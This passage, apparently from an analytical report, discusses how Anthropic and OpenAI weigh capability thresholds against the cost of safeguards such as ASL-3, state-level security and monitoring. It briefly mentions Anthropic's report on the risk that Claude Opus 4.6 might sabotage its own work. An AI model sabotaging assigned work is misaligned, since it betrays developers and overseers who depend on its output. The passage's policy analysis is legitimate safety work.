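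Anthropic's 2026 policy also puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This approach suits ambiguous evidence better, but makes it harder for outsiders to say that a particular weakness in elicitation should have changed the decision.

The cost of the safeguards helps explain why a developer would argue that its model lacks the capability at this level when it had chosen precaution at the level below. Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3 by itself at reasonable cost, but warned that the protections for higher levels might be "outright impossible" without collective action. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". In the earlier formula, *C* is now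 so large that the decision depends on the exact value of *q*, which cannot be determined from the tests.

Anthropic has reduced that burden by promising less. For novel weapons, it plans only to extend protections of ASL-3 strength or better to more kinds of use, while recommending that the whole industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. This makes it easier for Anthropic to be cautious about the threshold, but its safeguards may fall short of what it believes the danger calls for. A developer that promised the full safeguards would have a stronger reason to insist that its model was below the threshold.

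OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a developer can still choose precaution when the safeguards are expensive. But this was easier because OpenAI could build most of the safeguards within weeks, including monitoring, isolated test environments and restricted access, and because OpenAI itself judged them sufficient.

For automated AI research, Anthropic has tried a middle course. In February 2026, it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold but did not want to rely solely on the increasingly subjective assessments behind that finding. Anthropic therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Such a report costs far less than security against state attackers, and outsiders can criticise its argument, but it does not protect the weights from theft.
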